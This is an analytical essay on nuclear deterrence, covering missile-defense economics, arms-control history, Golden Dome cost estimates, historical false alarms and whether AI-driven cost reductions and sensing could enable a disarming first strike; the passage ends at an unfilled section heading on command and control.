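Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles carrying three warheads apiece, and each has a shield that can stop 20 warheads. If one country waits and the other fires everything, 300 warheads arrive, the shield stops 20, and the other 280 destroy the country. If that country instead strikes first and destroys 95 of the enemy's missiles, the enemy has five missiles and 15 warheads left, and the shield can stop them all.

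A missile defense could therefore save a country that strikes first, even if it would be nearly useless to one that waits. Both governments can work this out, and each knows that the other can. In a crisis, even a government that wants peace might strike first because it fears that its rival is about to.

The example is a favorable case for the attacker, who must destroy 95 of 100 missiles and then rely on a shield that has never faced a real attack. But a shield still makes the attacker's task easier, because the attacker can miss a few launchers instead of having to destroy practically all of them.

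A shield also gives the rival a reason to build more missiles. Whether the extra missiles restore the rival's ability to retaliate depends largely on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends on weapons. Govind Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an article for AI Frontiers. The defender spends $10 for every $1 the attacker spends, so an equally rich attacker can always stay ahead. The ratio could fall if interceptors became much cheaper, perhaps through AI-assisted engineering.

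American strategists argued about the exact ratio through the 1950s and 1960s. According to an encyclopedia entry on doc.surf, missiles with several independently targeted warheads ended the argument. An attacker could add several warheads by building one missile, while the defender needed dozens of short-range interceptors to counter it.

There are reasonable arguments for missile shields. A shield might stop an accidental launch or an attack by a state with a handful of missiles, and in those cases it could work without anyone striking first. Deliberately leaving one's own citizens exposed also seems perverse. When American officials proposed limits on missile defense in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reportedly replied that defense was moral and offense immoral, though his government signed a treaty limiting defenses in 1972.

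### From the ABM Treaty to the end of New START

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defensive sites each, one for the capital and one for a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviets kept theirs around Moscow, and the Americans briefly operated one at a missile field in North Dakota. Both countries had agreed to leave nearly all their people undefended. This makes sense only if they accepted that exposed cities made war less likely, or at least that a race to protect them would be expensive and futile.

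The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002. President George W. Bush argued that it prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states that had a few missiles. That January, the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that a ground-based missile defense system would cost $23 billion to $64 billion through 2015 and space-based lasers $56 billion to $68 billion through 2025, according to Boese's *Congressional Budget Office Projects Missile Defense Costs*.

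Later events did not clearly prove either side right. Vladimir Putin called the American withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and both countries kept reducing their deployed warheads for years afterwards. But in 2018 he presented a set of new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, which he described as an answer to American missile defenses. Russia might have wanted some of them anyway. The American system was also too small to test the theory properly, because it could not have stopped more than a small fraction of a Russian attack.

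New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and in its preamble the two countries recognized that defenses matter more as offensive arsenals shrink. Since it expired in February 2026, no treaty has limited either the two countries' long-range nuclear forces or their missile defenses, for the first time since 1972. Each country can now respond to the other's defenses by deploying more warheads, and each has to consider that the other may do so.

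### Golden Dome

The existing American defense against intercontinental missiles has 44 interceptors, in Alaska and California. As the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* explains, even a moderate-sized attack would overwhelm them. If crews fired four interceptors at each warhead to be fairly sure of hitting it, they could engage only eleven of the almost 1,800 warheads Russia has deployed.

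In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far more ambitious system, now called Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in space. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports the competing cost estimates. Trump said in May 2025 that the system would cost $175 billion and take three years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, later raised the figure to $185 billion. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* estimated that a system that could do what Trump's order describes would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

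Most of that money would go to the interceptors in space. They would attack missiles in the boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, before a missile can release its warheads. This would remove the attacker's advantage from putting several warheads on one missile. But a satellite has to be close to the launch site when the missile launches, and at any given time most of the satellites are elsewhere over the Earth. The satellites would also have to fly so low that atmospheric drag would limit their life to about five years.

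The CBO calculated that engaging ten missiles launched almost at once would take 7,800 satellites, with nearly 1,600 replacements a year. Building and replacing them would cost about $720 billion over 20 years, or $72 billion for each missile the system could engage. Even if a new missile and its silo cost the attacker $200 million, the defender would spend about 360 times as much. The comparison is rough, since the attacker would also have running costs and the same satellites could engage ten missiles from almost anywhere, but no plausible correction would bring the ratio near one.

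Guetlein rejects the estimate and says the CBO is not pricing what he is building. He may be right, because the Defense Department has not published its design, and PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) notes that the CBO called its analysis "one illustrative approach". The actual program may be much smaller. Twelve companies are developing prototypes of the space interceptors under agreements worth up to $3.2 billion, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*, but Guetlein told lawmakers that the interceptors would not go into production if they proved unaffordable. MeriTalk gives 2035 as the expected completion date. Fox 5 DC's *Trump's Golden Dome would cost over $1 trillion, CBO projects* reports that Congress had approved about $24 billion by May 2026.

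Even the $1.2 trillion system would not protect the country from Russia or China. The CBO sized the space layer for a regional opponent such as North Korea and expected that a full-scale attack by a major power could overwhelm it. The CBO also distinguished engaging a missile from defeating it. Space.com's *Cost estimate for 'Golden Dome' missile defense system balloons to $1.2 trillion* quotes its explanation that "no defense works perfectly every time".

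Golden Dome could still affect deterrence between the great powers, because Russian and Chinese planners have to consider what they would have left after an American first strike. A system that can engage ten missiles hardly matters against hundreds, but it could matter a great deal if only five or ten survived. The United States would first have to destroy nearly all of the other side's arsenal, including submarines at sea, and then trust an untested system to stop the rest. China has more reason to worry than Russia because its arsenal is much smaller.

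### Whether anyone can measure the balance

Scholars have disagreed for decades about how to measure whether offense or defense has the advantage. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed to hold it. If a defender has deployed forces worth $1 billion and the attacker needs $3 billion worth to defeat them, the ratio is 3 to 1.

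Others define the balance much more broadly. Stephen Van Evera, writing in the same year, included diplomatic as well as military conditions. He also thought that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he used "offense dominant" to mean only that attacking was easier than usual. Two scholars can therefore describe the same period differently while agreeing on the facts. The Cato Institute complains that the field "became confused over how to measure the balance" and even over its central variables.

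Stephen Biddle, an American military analyst, raises a deeper objection, that results depend more on how armies use their weapons than on the weapons themselves. In *Military Power* (2004) he discussed two battles whose results a theory based on technology would not predict. In March 1918 the German army broke through British lines in France with much the same weapons that had produced years of deadlock. In July 1944 a British attack near Caen stalled against a deep German defense, despite the attackers' large superiority in tanks and aircraft.

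Keir Lieber, a political scientist at Georgetown University, doubts that the offense-defense balance much influences decisions about war. In *War and the Engineers* (2005), he argued that leaders rarely chose war or peace because technology favored offense or defense. He later disputed the standard example of such influence, the outbreak of World War I, arguing that German planners in 1914 expected a long and bloody war and went ahead anyway. If so, a better understanding of how trenches and machine guns favored defenders might not have stopped them.

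Glaser and Kaufmann answer the point about tactics by assuming that both sides use their forces as well as they can, so bad generalship counts as a separate cause of defeat, not a change in the balance. This keeps the definition intact but makes the balance less useful for prediction, because real armies often fight badly. Supporters of the theory can answer Lieber that leaders' beliefs about the balance are what matter, a point Jervis often made. But this reply makes the theory hard to refute, because if leaders act against the balance, supporters can always say the leaders misjudged it.

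Biddle's objection applies less to nuclear attacks on cities than to tank battles. Tactics can decide whether an army breaks through a line, but they can't save a city if even one warhead gets through. The objection applies more to attacks on nuclear forces, where the result would depend on how well each side hid its submarines, moved its missiles and got orders to its forces.

Lieber's objection may be more serious. If secure retaliation made security as cheap and as independent of the rival's spending as Jervis described, the superpowers should have stopped at a few hundred warheads each, but they built tens of thousands. Jervis's partial explanation was that governments may think a larger arsenal makes them look more determined, and that if both sides believe this, the numbers start to matter in a crisis. That may well be true, but it means the physical balance allowed the two countries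 to stop racing but did not force them to.

### What happens when both sides spend more

A single cost ratio can also mislead because the ratio often changes as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that even if $3 million of attack defeats $1 million of defense, $6 million may not defeat $2 million. Half a wall along a border, for example, is nearly worthless because attackers can walk around it. France's Maginot Line was strong where it stood, but the German army went around it through Belgium. Doubling a defender's budget can therefore do far more than double its protection if the extra money closes the gap.

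Their model of an invasion has a front with ten places where the attacker might break through. One unit is the largest force that can usefully fight at one place, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it has to overcome there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If each side has two units, the defender has 0.2 at every place. The attacker sends a full unit to each of two places, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units through in total. The same calculation for other equal forces gives:

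| Units on each side | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

The two sides always have equal numbers of troops, but as both add more, the attacker's success first rises and then disappears. Extra troops initially let the attacker exploit gaps in the line, until the defender has enough to cover all of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for unknown software flaws, and think drone swarms might follow it.

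They expect missile defense to be an exception. They consider missiles fired at a warship, where each interceptor has a probability P of destroying the missile it is aimed at. If the attacker fires A missiles, the defender fires D interceptors spread evenly among them, and a missile that gets past them hits with probability Q, then the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If the attacker doubles its missiles and the defender doubles its interceptors, the ratio of interceptors to missiles (D/A) stays the same, but twice as many missiles hit their targets. The defender could prevent this only by filling the air so densely with interceptors that no missile could pass. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

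A defense that stops most nuclear warheads can still lose many cities. Suppose that interceptors work 80% of the time, that the defender fires two at each warhead, and that every warhead that gets through destroys a city. Each warhead then has a 4% chance of getting through. Against 10 warheads, the defender loses 0.4 cities on average and has about a two-in-three chance of losing none. Against 100, it loses four on average, and its chance of losing none is below 2%. Against 1,000, it loses about 40, even though it has bought 2,000 interceptors.

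Large arsenals on both sides therefore tend to keep cities exposed, even when the defender matches every increase. Reducing arsenals has the opposite effect. If two countries cut their warheads from 1,000 to ten and their interceptors in proportion, each would have a fair chance of escaping retaliation altogether, and interceptors that had hardly mattered before might tempt one of them to strike first.

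## Why nuclear deterrence is fragile

Two countries that can each ruin the other in retaliation have strong reasons to avoid war, but they may still end up in one. If one fears that the other is about to attack, it may strike first to limit the damage to itself. A faulty sensor or a frightened officer may also cause a war that neither government wants. New weapons may leave nuclear forces that used to be safe vulnerable to attack, which makes both fear and error more dangerous.

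### Fear of surprise attack

Schelling introduced the problem with the example of a burglar. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and either of them may fire in self-defense.

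A simplified case shows when this kind of fear would justify a nuclear attack. Suppose a government suffers no harm if there is peace, 100 units of harm if it is struck first, and 80 if it strikes first, because the rival retaliates with whatever survives. If p is the probability that the rival is about to strike, the expected harm from waiting is 100 × p. The government does better by striking only if this expected harm is more than 80, so p has to be above 80%, and few leaders would ever be that sure.

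Now suppose that better counterforce weapons would let the government destroy most of the rival's arsenal, reducing its loss from striking first to only 20. It should then strike whenever it thinks an attack is more than 20% likely. A moderate suspicion is now enough to start a war, even though the rival is no more hostile than before. In general, the threshold is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first, so deterrence becomes more fragile as the offense-defense balance shifts toward offense. If both arsenals are so secure that striking first saves nothing, the two losses are equal and no amount of fear justifies an attack.

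In Schelling's model of two rational governments that fear attack, the danger of war jumps instead of growing steadily as each side reacts to the other's fear. Suppose each government has a 10% chance of attacking for no good reason, perhaps through madness or accident, and both know it. If a government should strike first only when the chance of being attacked exceeds 20%, neither should strike. Each knows that the other can see this, so their fears add nothing to the original 10%. But if one government's chance of attacking rises to 25%, its rival should strike first. The first government can work this out, so it should strike too, and war is certain. With a threshold of 80%, the same rise would not have led either side to strike.

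A long crisis can have the same effect. If the rival has a 5% chance each week of attacking irrationally, the chance of an attack is about 19% over four weeks and 23% over five. A government whose threshold for striking first is 20%, and which expects the crisis to last five weeks, should therefore strike at once, because waiting gives the rival more chances to strike first.

A government may gain by making itself visibly less able to launch a surprise attack, because its rival then has less reason to strike first. Schelling compared this to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. He saw President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal the same way. Aerial inspection would let each side check on the other and also show that it was not preparing to attack.

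That reassurance is hard to give with nuclear forces. General Lee Butler, a former head of US Strategic Command, points out that an arsenal large enough to retaliate after an attack looks to the other side like one built for attacking first. *The Extortionist's Doctrine* (Scarry, 2024) describes his criticisms and cites post-Cold War interviews with 22 senior Soviet military figures. They had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike, and the evidence they cited most often included its accurate multiple-warhead missiles and the Pershing II missiles in Europe. People may exaggerate old fears in interviews, and the Soviet Union never attacked. But if their recollections are roughly right, Soviet leaders held back because striking first would have had severe consequences, not because they trusted American intentions.

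### Launch on warning

Schelling found one way that even rational governments can keep increasing each other's fear of attack, through their warning systems. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. With a given budget, a government can usually make one error rarer only by making the other more common. A government that grows more afraid of surprise will act on weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it will retaliate for an attack that hasn't happened. Its rival then has more to fear and also acts on weaker evidence.

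Schelling showed that two evenly matched rivals could be better off with no warning systems, as long as both preferred peace to a successful surprise attack. But they would have trouble enforcing an agreement that only made their systems less sensitive, because much depends on how long each government would wait to confirm a warning, which inspectors can't observe.

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before the warheads land. It appeals most to a country with many missiles in silos, because it might otherwise lose them. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from George Washington University's National Security Archive, reports that American satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles from the Soviet Union, while an older system gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from submarines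 near the coast. The president might have three to seven minutes to decide whether to launch.

The policy strengthens deterrence against a deliberate attack, because an attacker who expects to hit empty silos gains little by striking first. In the earlier example, the attacker's loss rises from 20 back toward 100. But the policy also raises the risk of war by mistake. In 1979 William Odom, a military adviser at the White House, objected to launch under attack, a similar option in the American war plan. According to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, he thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would only hit Soviet silos that were already empty.

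How much a government should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. On the worst day of a crisis, when a government might put the chance of attack at one in 100, the same alarm has about a 91% chance of being real. In a crisis, a government could therefore believe a false alarm that it would dismiss on an ordinary day.

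A country that has submarines at sea, and can get orders to them, can wait before launching. The Soviet Union tried another solution in the 1980s, a system named Perimeter, because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. If contact with the leaders was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. This reduced the pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. But Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that the system left launch orders to so few people and relied on so much automation.

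### False alarms and near misses

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships and aircraft forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface near Cuba, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, later gave a presentation describing searchlights, planes passing 20 to 30 meters overhead, and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire (National Security Archive, 2022). The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower and could not understand what was happening.

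According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, Savitsky thought war had begun. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signaling, not attacking, and calmed Savitsky down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

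How close this came to a nuclear explosion is disputed. Ketov was not aboard B-59, and the crew members who later supported his account had not witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov was there, but his public account did not mention any order to prepare the nuclear torpedo, or his own part in stopping it. He said only that a captain in that position could have thought he was under attack, dived, and used his weapons. Even this cautious version is alarming, because the captain would have made the decision instead of Kennedy or Khrushchev.

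On November 9, 1979, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which runs the missile warning system, mistakenly reported a massive Soviet attack, with about 1,400 missiles on its screens. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Software for testing the computers with a simulated attack had somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. The best-known account, which the Union of Concerned Scientists repeats, is that a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion.

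Accounts also differ on how quickly people recognized the mistake. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that after six minutes, leaders decided not to retaliate, when satellites had not confirmed the attack. According to a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". If that is right, people took longer to catch the error than the familiar story suggests.

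Other false alarms occurred around the same time. A month earlier, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), a radar had indicated a submarine-launched missile off Oregon, and Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". In June 1980, a NORAD computer began replacing zeros with twos in routine messages about the number of missiles launched, so that "000" became "002" or "200", and bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, but NORAD could not make it fail again in tests.

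In one of these incidents, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 incoming missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call President Carter when Odom phoned again to say that other sensors showed nothing. The Archive's 2012 account dates the incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, puts it on June 3, 1980.

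In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles had been launched. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Sunlight on clouds had probably triggered the alarm. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors would probably have waited for ground radars to confirm the attack, so the credit he has received for saving the world may be exaggerated. Still, a mistaken report from him would have been especially dangerous then, because relations with the United States were terrible and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

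In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket off Norway that resembled an American submarine missile. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the briefcase he would use to authorize a nuclear launch. Some experts doubt that the alarm was as serious as he implied. The alarm involved a single rocket, which soon proved to be heading away from Russia, at a time when nobody expected war.

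These incidents can support opposite conclusions. In each, a person or a second sensor prevented disaster. Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, expected more false alarms but trusted such "human safeguards" to prevent any irreversible action. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, whose *The Limits of Safety* (1993) is the standard study of American nuclear accidents, was less reassured. He pointed out that if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis, officers might have sent up the bombers or done something worse.

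Coincidences can produce false warnings of attack. On October 28, 1962, radar operators in New Jersey told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. According to Sagan, the operators had been running a test tape of an attack from Cuba just as a satellite appeared over the horizon. NORAD learned that the report was false when no explosion occurred in Tampa.

### Better accuracy and better sensors

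In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that technical progress is making retaliatory forces easier to destroy, and that nuclear deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent". According to their summary for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017.

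For an attack on 200 silos, these rates imply:

| Warheads aimed at each silo | Average number of silos surviving, 1985 | Average number surviving, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 20 |
| 2 | 166 | 2 |
| 3 | 151 | 0.2 |

The table assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. In 1985 a second warhead would often have been wasted, because a first warhead that missed could destroy or deflect it by exploding. Lieber and Press think greater accuracy has removed this problem, because missiles that don't fail in flight will hit their targets. An attacker can therefore assign several warheads to each silo to make up for those that fail.

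Accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads and detonate them high enough to avoid most fallout. An attack on silos might then kill far fewer civilians, which removes one reason not to attempt it.

Hiding weapons is becoming harder too. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then, the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can send their data to commanders much faster. Lieber and Press add that submarines have not always been safe, because at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

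In *Article Review 88*, Ludvik (2017) accepts the general trend but finds parts of Lieber and Press's argument exaggerated. Modern submarine hunting is so secret that they had to rely on Cold War evidence about Soviet submarines, which does not show how vulnerable submarines are now. Their analysis of mobile missiles covers North Korea's roads, and they concede in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. Ludvik also notes that small nuclear arsenals have always been vulnerable, yet no great power has tried to destroy one. Conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography all helped to prevent such an attack.

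Calculations about silos have overstated the danger before. In 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a more accurate guidance system, and simple calculations suggested that it would soon be able to destroy most American land-based missiles. Fear of this "window of vulnerability" dominated American strategic debate for years. But Bunn and Tsipis argued in 1983 that the calculations understated the uncertainties of such an attack. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) used Soviet records to show that the missiles had been less accurate than the Americans feared. By then the scare had helped justify the Trident II, a very accurate submarine missile that now threatens other countries' silos.

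According to the essay *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, some supporters of deterrence argue that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is enough. This argument is less reassuring when a government already expects to be attacked.

Lieber and Press nevertheless recommend that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and not reduce its arsenal. They believe these weapons could discourage enemies from starting conventional wars and limit the damage if deterrence fails, though they admit arms races may follow. The surprise-attack model also suggests that a better American first strike lowers the level of fear at which the United States should attack. Its rivals can do the same calculation, so they have more reason to attack first or to launch on warning.

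### What eighty years without nuclear war prove

If the risk of nuclear war is r each year, the chance of at least one war in 80 years is

1 − (1 − r)^80

Eighty years without a nuclear war would be unsurprising whether the yearly risk was 1% or 0.1%. The chance of avoiding war for that long is about 45% at the higher risk and 92% at the lower.

The record favors the lower estimate by only about two to one, which is weak evidence for choosing between estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now give about 67% to the lower estimate and 33% to the higher one. The record is stronger evidence against much higher risks, since at 5% a year the chance of 80 years without nuclear war would be below 2%.

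The risk was surely not the same every year. Kennedy reportedly thought the odds of war in October 1962 had been between one in three and even. If the odds were one in three, that crisis contributed as much risk as 80 years at 0.5% a year. An average is also a poor basis for estimating future risk if the number of nuclear powers or the vulnerability of their forces changes.

Near misses provide some additional evidence, but people who agree on what happened during the 1979 false alarm can still disagree about whether it carried a 5% or a 0.5% risk of war.

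### Waltz and Sagan

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought deterrence was robust enough that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer. He and Sagan set out their disagreement in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Waltz argued that leaders have often started conventional wars because they expected to win quickly, and have often been wrong. In his view, the consequences of being wrong in a nuclear war are so severe and so obvious that even a reckless or badly informed leader can understand them.

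Waltz therefore thought deterrence required neither large arsenals nor delicate calculations. An attacker would have to be certain of destroying every weapon, and no general could promise that. Even a poor country with a few warheads could hide some of them, and would guard them carefully because it had so few. He also thought Cold War crises supported his view, since leaders became more cautious as war came closer, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did when they both looked for a way out of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962.

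Sagan replied that Waltz was describing what sensible states should do, while actual nuclear forces are run by large military organizations with their own habits and interests. Some senior American officers favored preventive war against the Soviet Union in the early 1950s. The US Air Force was slow to protect its bombers until outside analysts such as Wohlstetter pressed it to do so. A military organization may fail to build a survivable force even when its country needs one, particularly if civilian control is weak.

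Accidents worried Sagan for a similar reason. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that some accidents are normal in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. Safeguards do not always help, because each one adds complexity. For example, test programs meant to keep NORAD's computers reliable caused the false alarm of 1979. Organizations may also learn too little from such events, since it is easier to blame a cheap chip or a careless technician than the design of the whole system. NORAD's record is mixed. It failed to prevent another false alarm seven months later, in June 1980, but it did not launch fighters as it had in 1979.

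India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later, Pakistani soldiers crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-held Kashmir and started a war that killed more than a thousand people. Waltz could point out that both sides kept the fighting limited, but Sagan thought it mattered more that Pakistani officers had apparently believed their nuclear weapons made it safe to start the operation.

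Waltz's argument is strongest for cases of deliberate attack in peacetime and much weaker when someone believes that war has already begun. If Ketov's account is right, Savitsky no longer saw peace as an option when he called for the torpedo, so the threat of retaliation could not have restrained him.

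## Whether AI could upset the nuclear balance

Waltz trusted deterrence partly because no general could promise to destroy every enemy weapon. Some writers think AI could eventually let a general make that promise. To escape retaliation, an attacker could destroy the rival's weapons before they are launched, disable the NC3 systems that carry the launch order, or intercept the missiles in flight. An attacker that combined these methods would not need any of them to work perfectly.

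### The argument from cheaper weapons

In June 2026, Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in detail that AI could make a disarming strike affordable. He thinks such a strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive, and that AI could change that by doing most of the design, engineering and paperwork that make military hardware cost so much. He expects the cost of developing and building such hardware to fall about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country well ahead in AI could then buy satellites to find launchers, accurate missiles to destroy them and interceptors to stop any missiles that survived, while its rival still paid the old prices.

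In his main example, AI reverses the cost-exchange ratio for missile defense. An interceptor that costs $10 million today might cost $100,000, while the missile it stops still costs $1 million. The defender would then spend 10 cents for each dollar its rival spent on missiles, instead of $10. But the example assumes a hundredfold drop in the price of interceptors. He forecasts a tenfold drop, which would bring the price down to $1 million, the same as the missile's.

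Even a tenfold cost reduction is a lot to expect. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, administration 21% to 22%, and the direct cost of what they sell 31% to 51%. If AI eliminated research, development and administration costs but left direct costs unchanged, total costs would fall by only half to two-thirds. A tenfold reduction would also require direct costs to fall by about 70% to 80%.

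Pimpale answers that components are expensive for the same reasons as rockets. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers testing and research, spread over very few units. That makes large savings plausible, but somebody still has to test the hardware. In a longer version of the argument, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale accepts that the pace of physical experiments would eventually limit how much AI could speed up development.

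Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think nuclear states will probably keep their ability to retaliate. In their interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, they go through the same weapons and find that each faces hard physical problems and fairly cheap countermeasures.

### Finding submarines

Under some conditions, a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect. Satellites with lasers might detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 meters, though only in clear weather. Pimpale would use large numbers of both kinds of satellite, with underwater drones to follow each submarine once the satellites had found it. AI would steer the drones and combine their data with sonar, magnetic sensors and intercepted signals, picking out patterns too faint for people to notice.

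Submarines are hard to find in the ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so navies search mainly by sound, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Most underwater drones have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that monitoring even the narrow passages British and Chinese submarines must use would take a great many sensors. Building those sensors would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

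An attacker has to follow every submarine almost continuously until the missiles arrive, because submarines keep moving. If a submarine travels at 20 kilometers an hour and a nuclear warhead can destroy it from 5 kilometers away, one warhead is enough when the missile arrives within 15 minutes of the last sighting. After an hour, the attacker would need at least 16 warheads to cover everywhere the submarine might be, and after six hours at least 576. China has about 620 warheads in total.

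The defender can interfere with the search for its submarines by jamming or sabotaging sensors, or by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China generally keep their missile submarines near home, where they can protect them with their own sensor networks. Winter-Levy cites a paper by Tom Stefanick that analyzes many of these moves and countermoves. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least the next 20 years. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed only one could still lose most of its cities.

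Navies have struggled to keep their submarines hidden before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviets were slow to adapt, but according to Winter-Levy, the American advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike.

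A 20-year forecast also depends on how fast science advances. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at today's rate, and the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. They offer this as an illustration and say that nobody can yet estimate how much AI will speed up such research.

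### Finding mobile launchers

AI can already do something close to what an attacker would need to find missiles carried on trucks. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and software can search them much faster. China has driven many of its launchers through Beijing in parades, so there are plenty of photographs for training the software. According to Winter-Levy, unclassified studies usually assume that the attacker would bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. Narrowing that area would let the attacker use far fewer warheads.

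But software that is right 99% of the time may still not be good enough. Suppose a country hides 100 launchers among 100,000 similar trucks, and the software recognizes 99% of the launchers but mistakes 1% of the other trucks for launchers. On average, it would pick out 99 launchers and 999 ordinary trucks, and miss one launcher. The attacker would have to examine or strike more than a thousand targets and could still face retaliation. Horowitz points out that the attacker would also have to send each position to a missile, and the launcher might move before the missile arrived.

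Countermeasures can be simple and don't require AI as good as the attacker's. Lalwani mentions netting over roads, decoy vehicles, and short moves at night or under cloud, though radar satellites work in the dark and through cloud. In a crisis, a country could also shoot down satellites to create gaps in coverage.

Pimpale thinks an attacker could avoid much of this difficulty by striking without warning in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, most submarines are in port, and bombers are at known airfields. The attacker would still have to find the few submarines at sea and destroy the silos before their missiles could launch. If the attacker's own submarines fired from near the coast, their missiles might reach inland targets in under ten minutes. But peacetime is when governments have the least reason to start a nuclear war. In a crisis, when fear of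 being attacked might persuade them to strike first, the launchers and submarines would probably have dispersed.

### Disabling command and control

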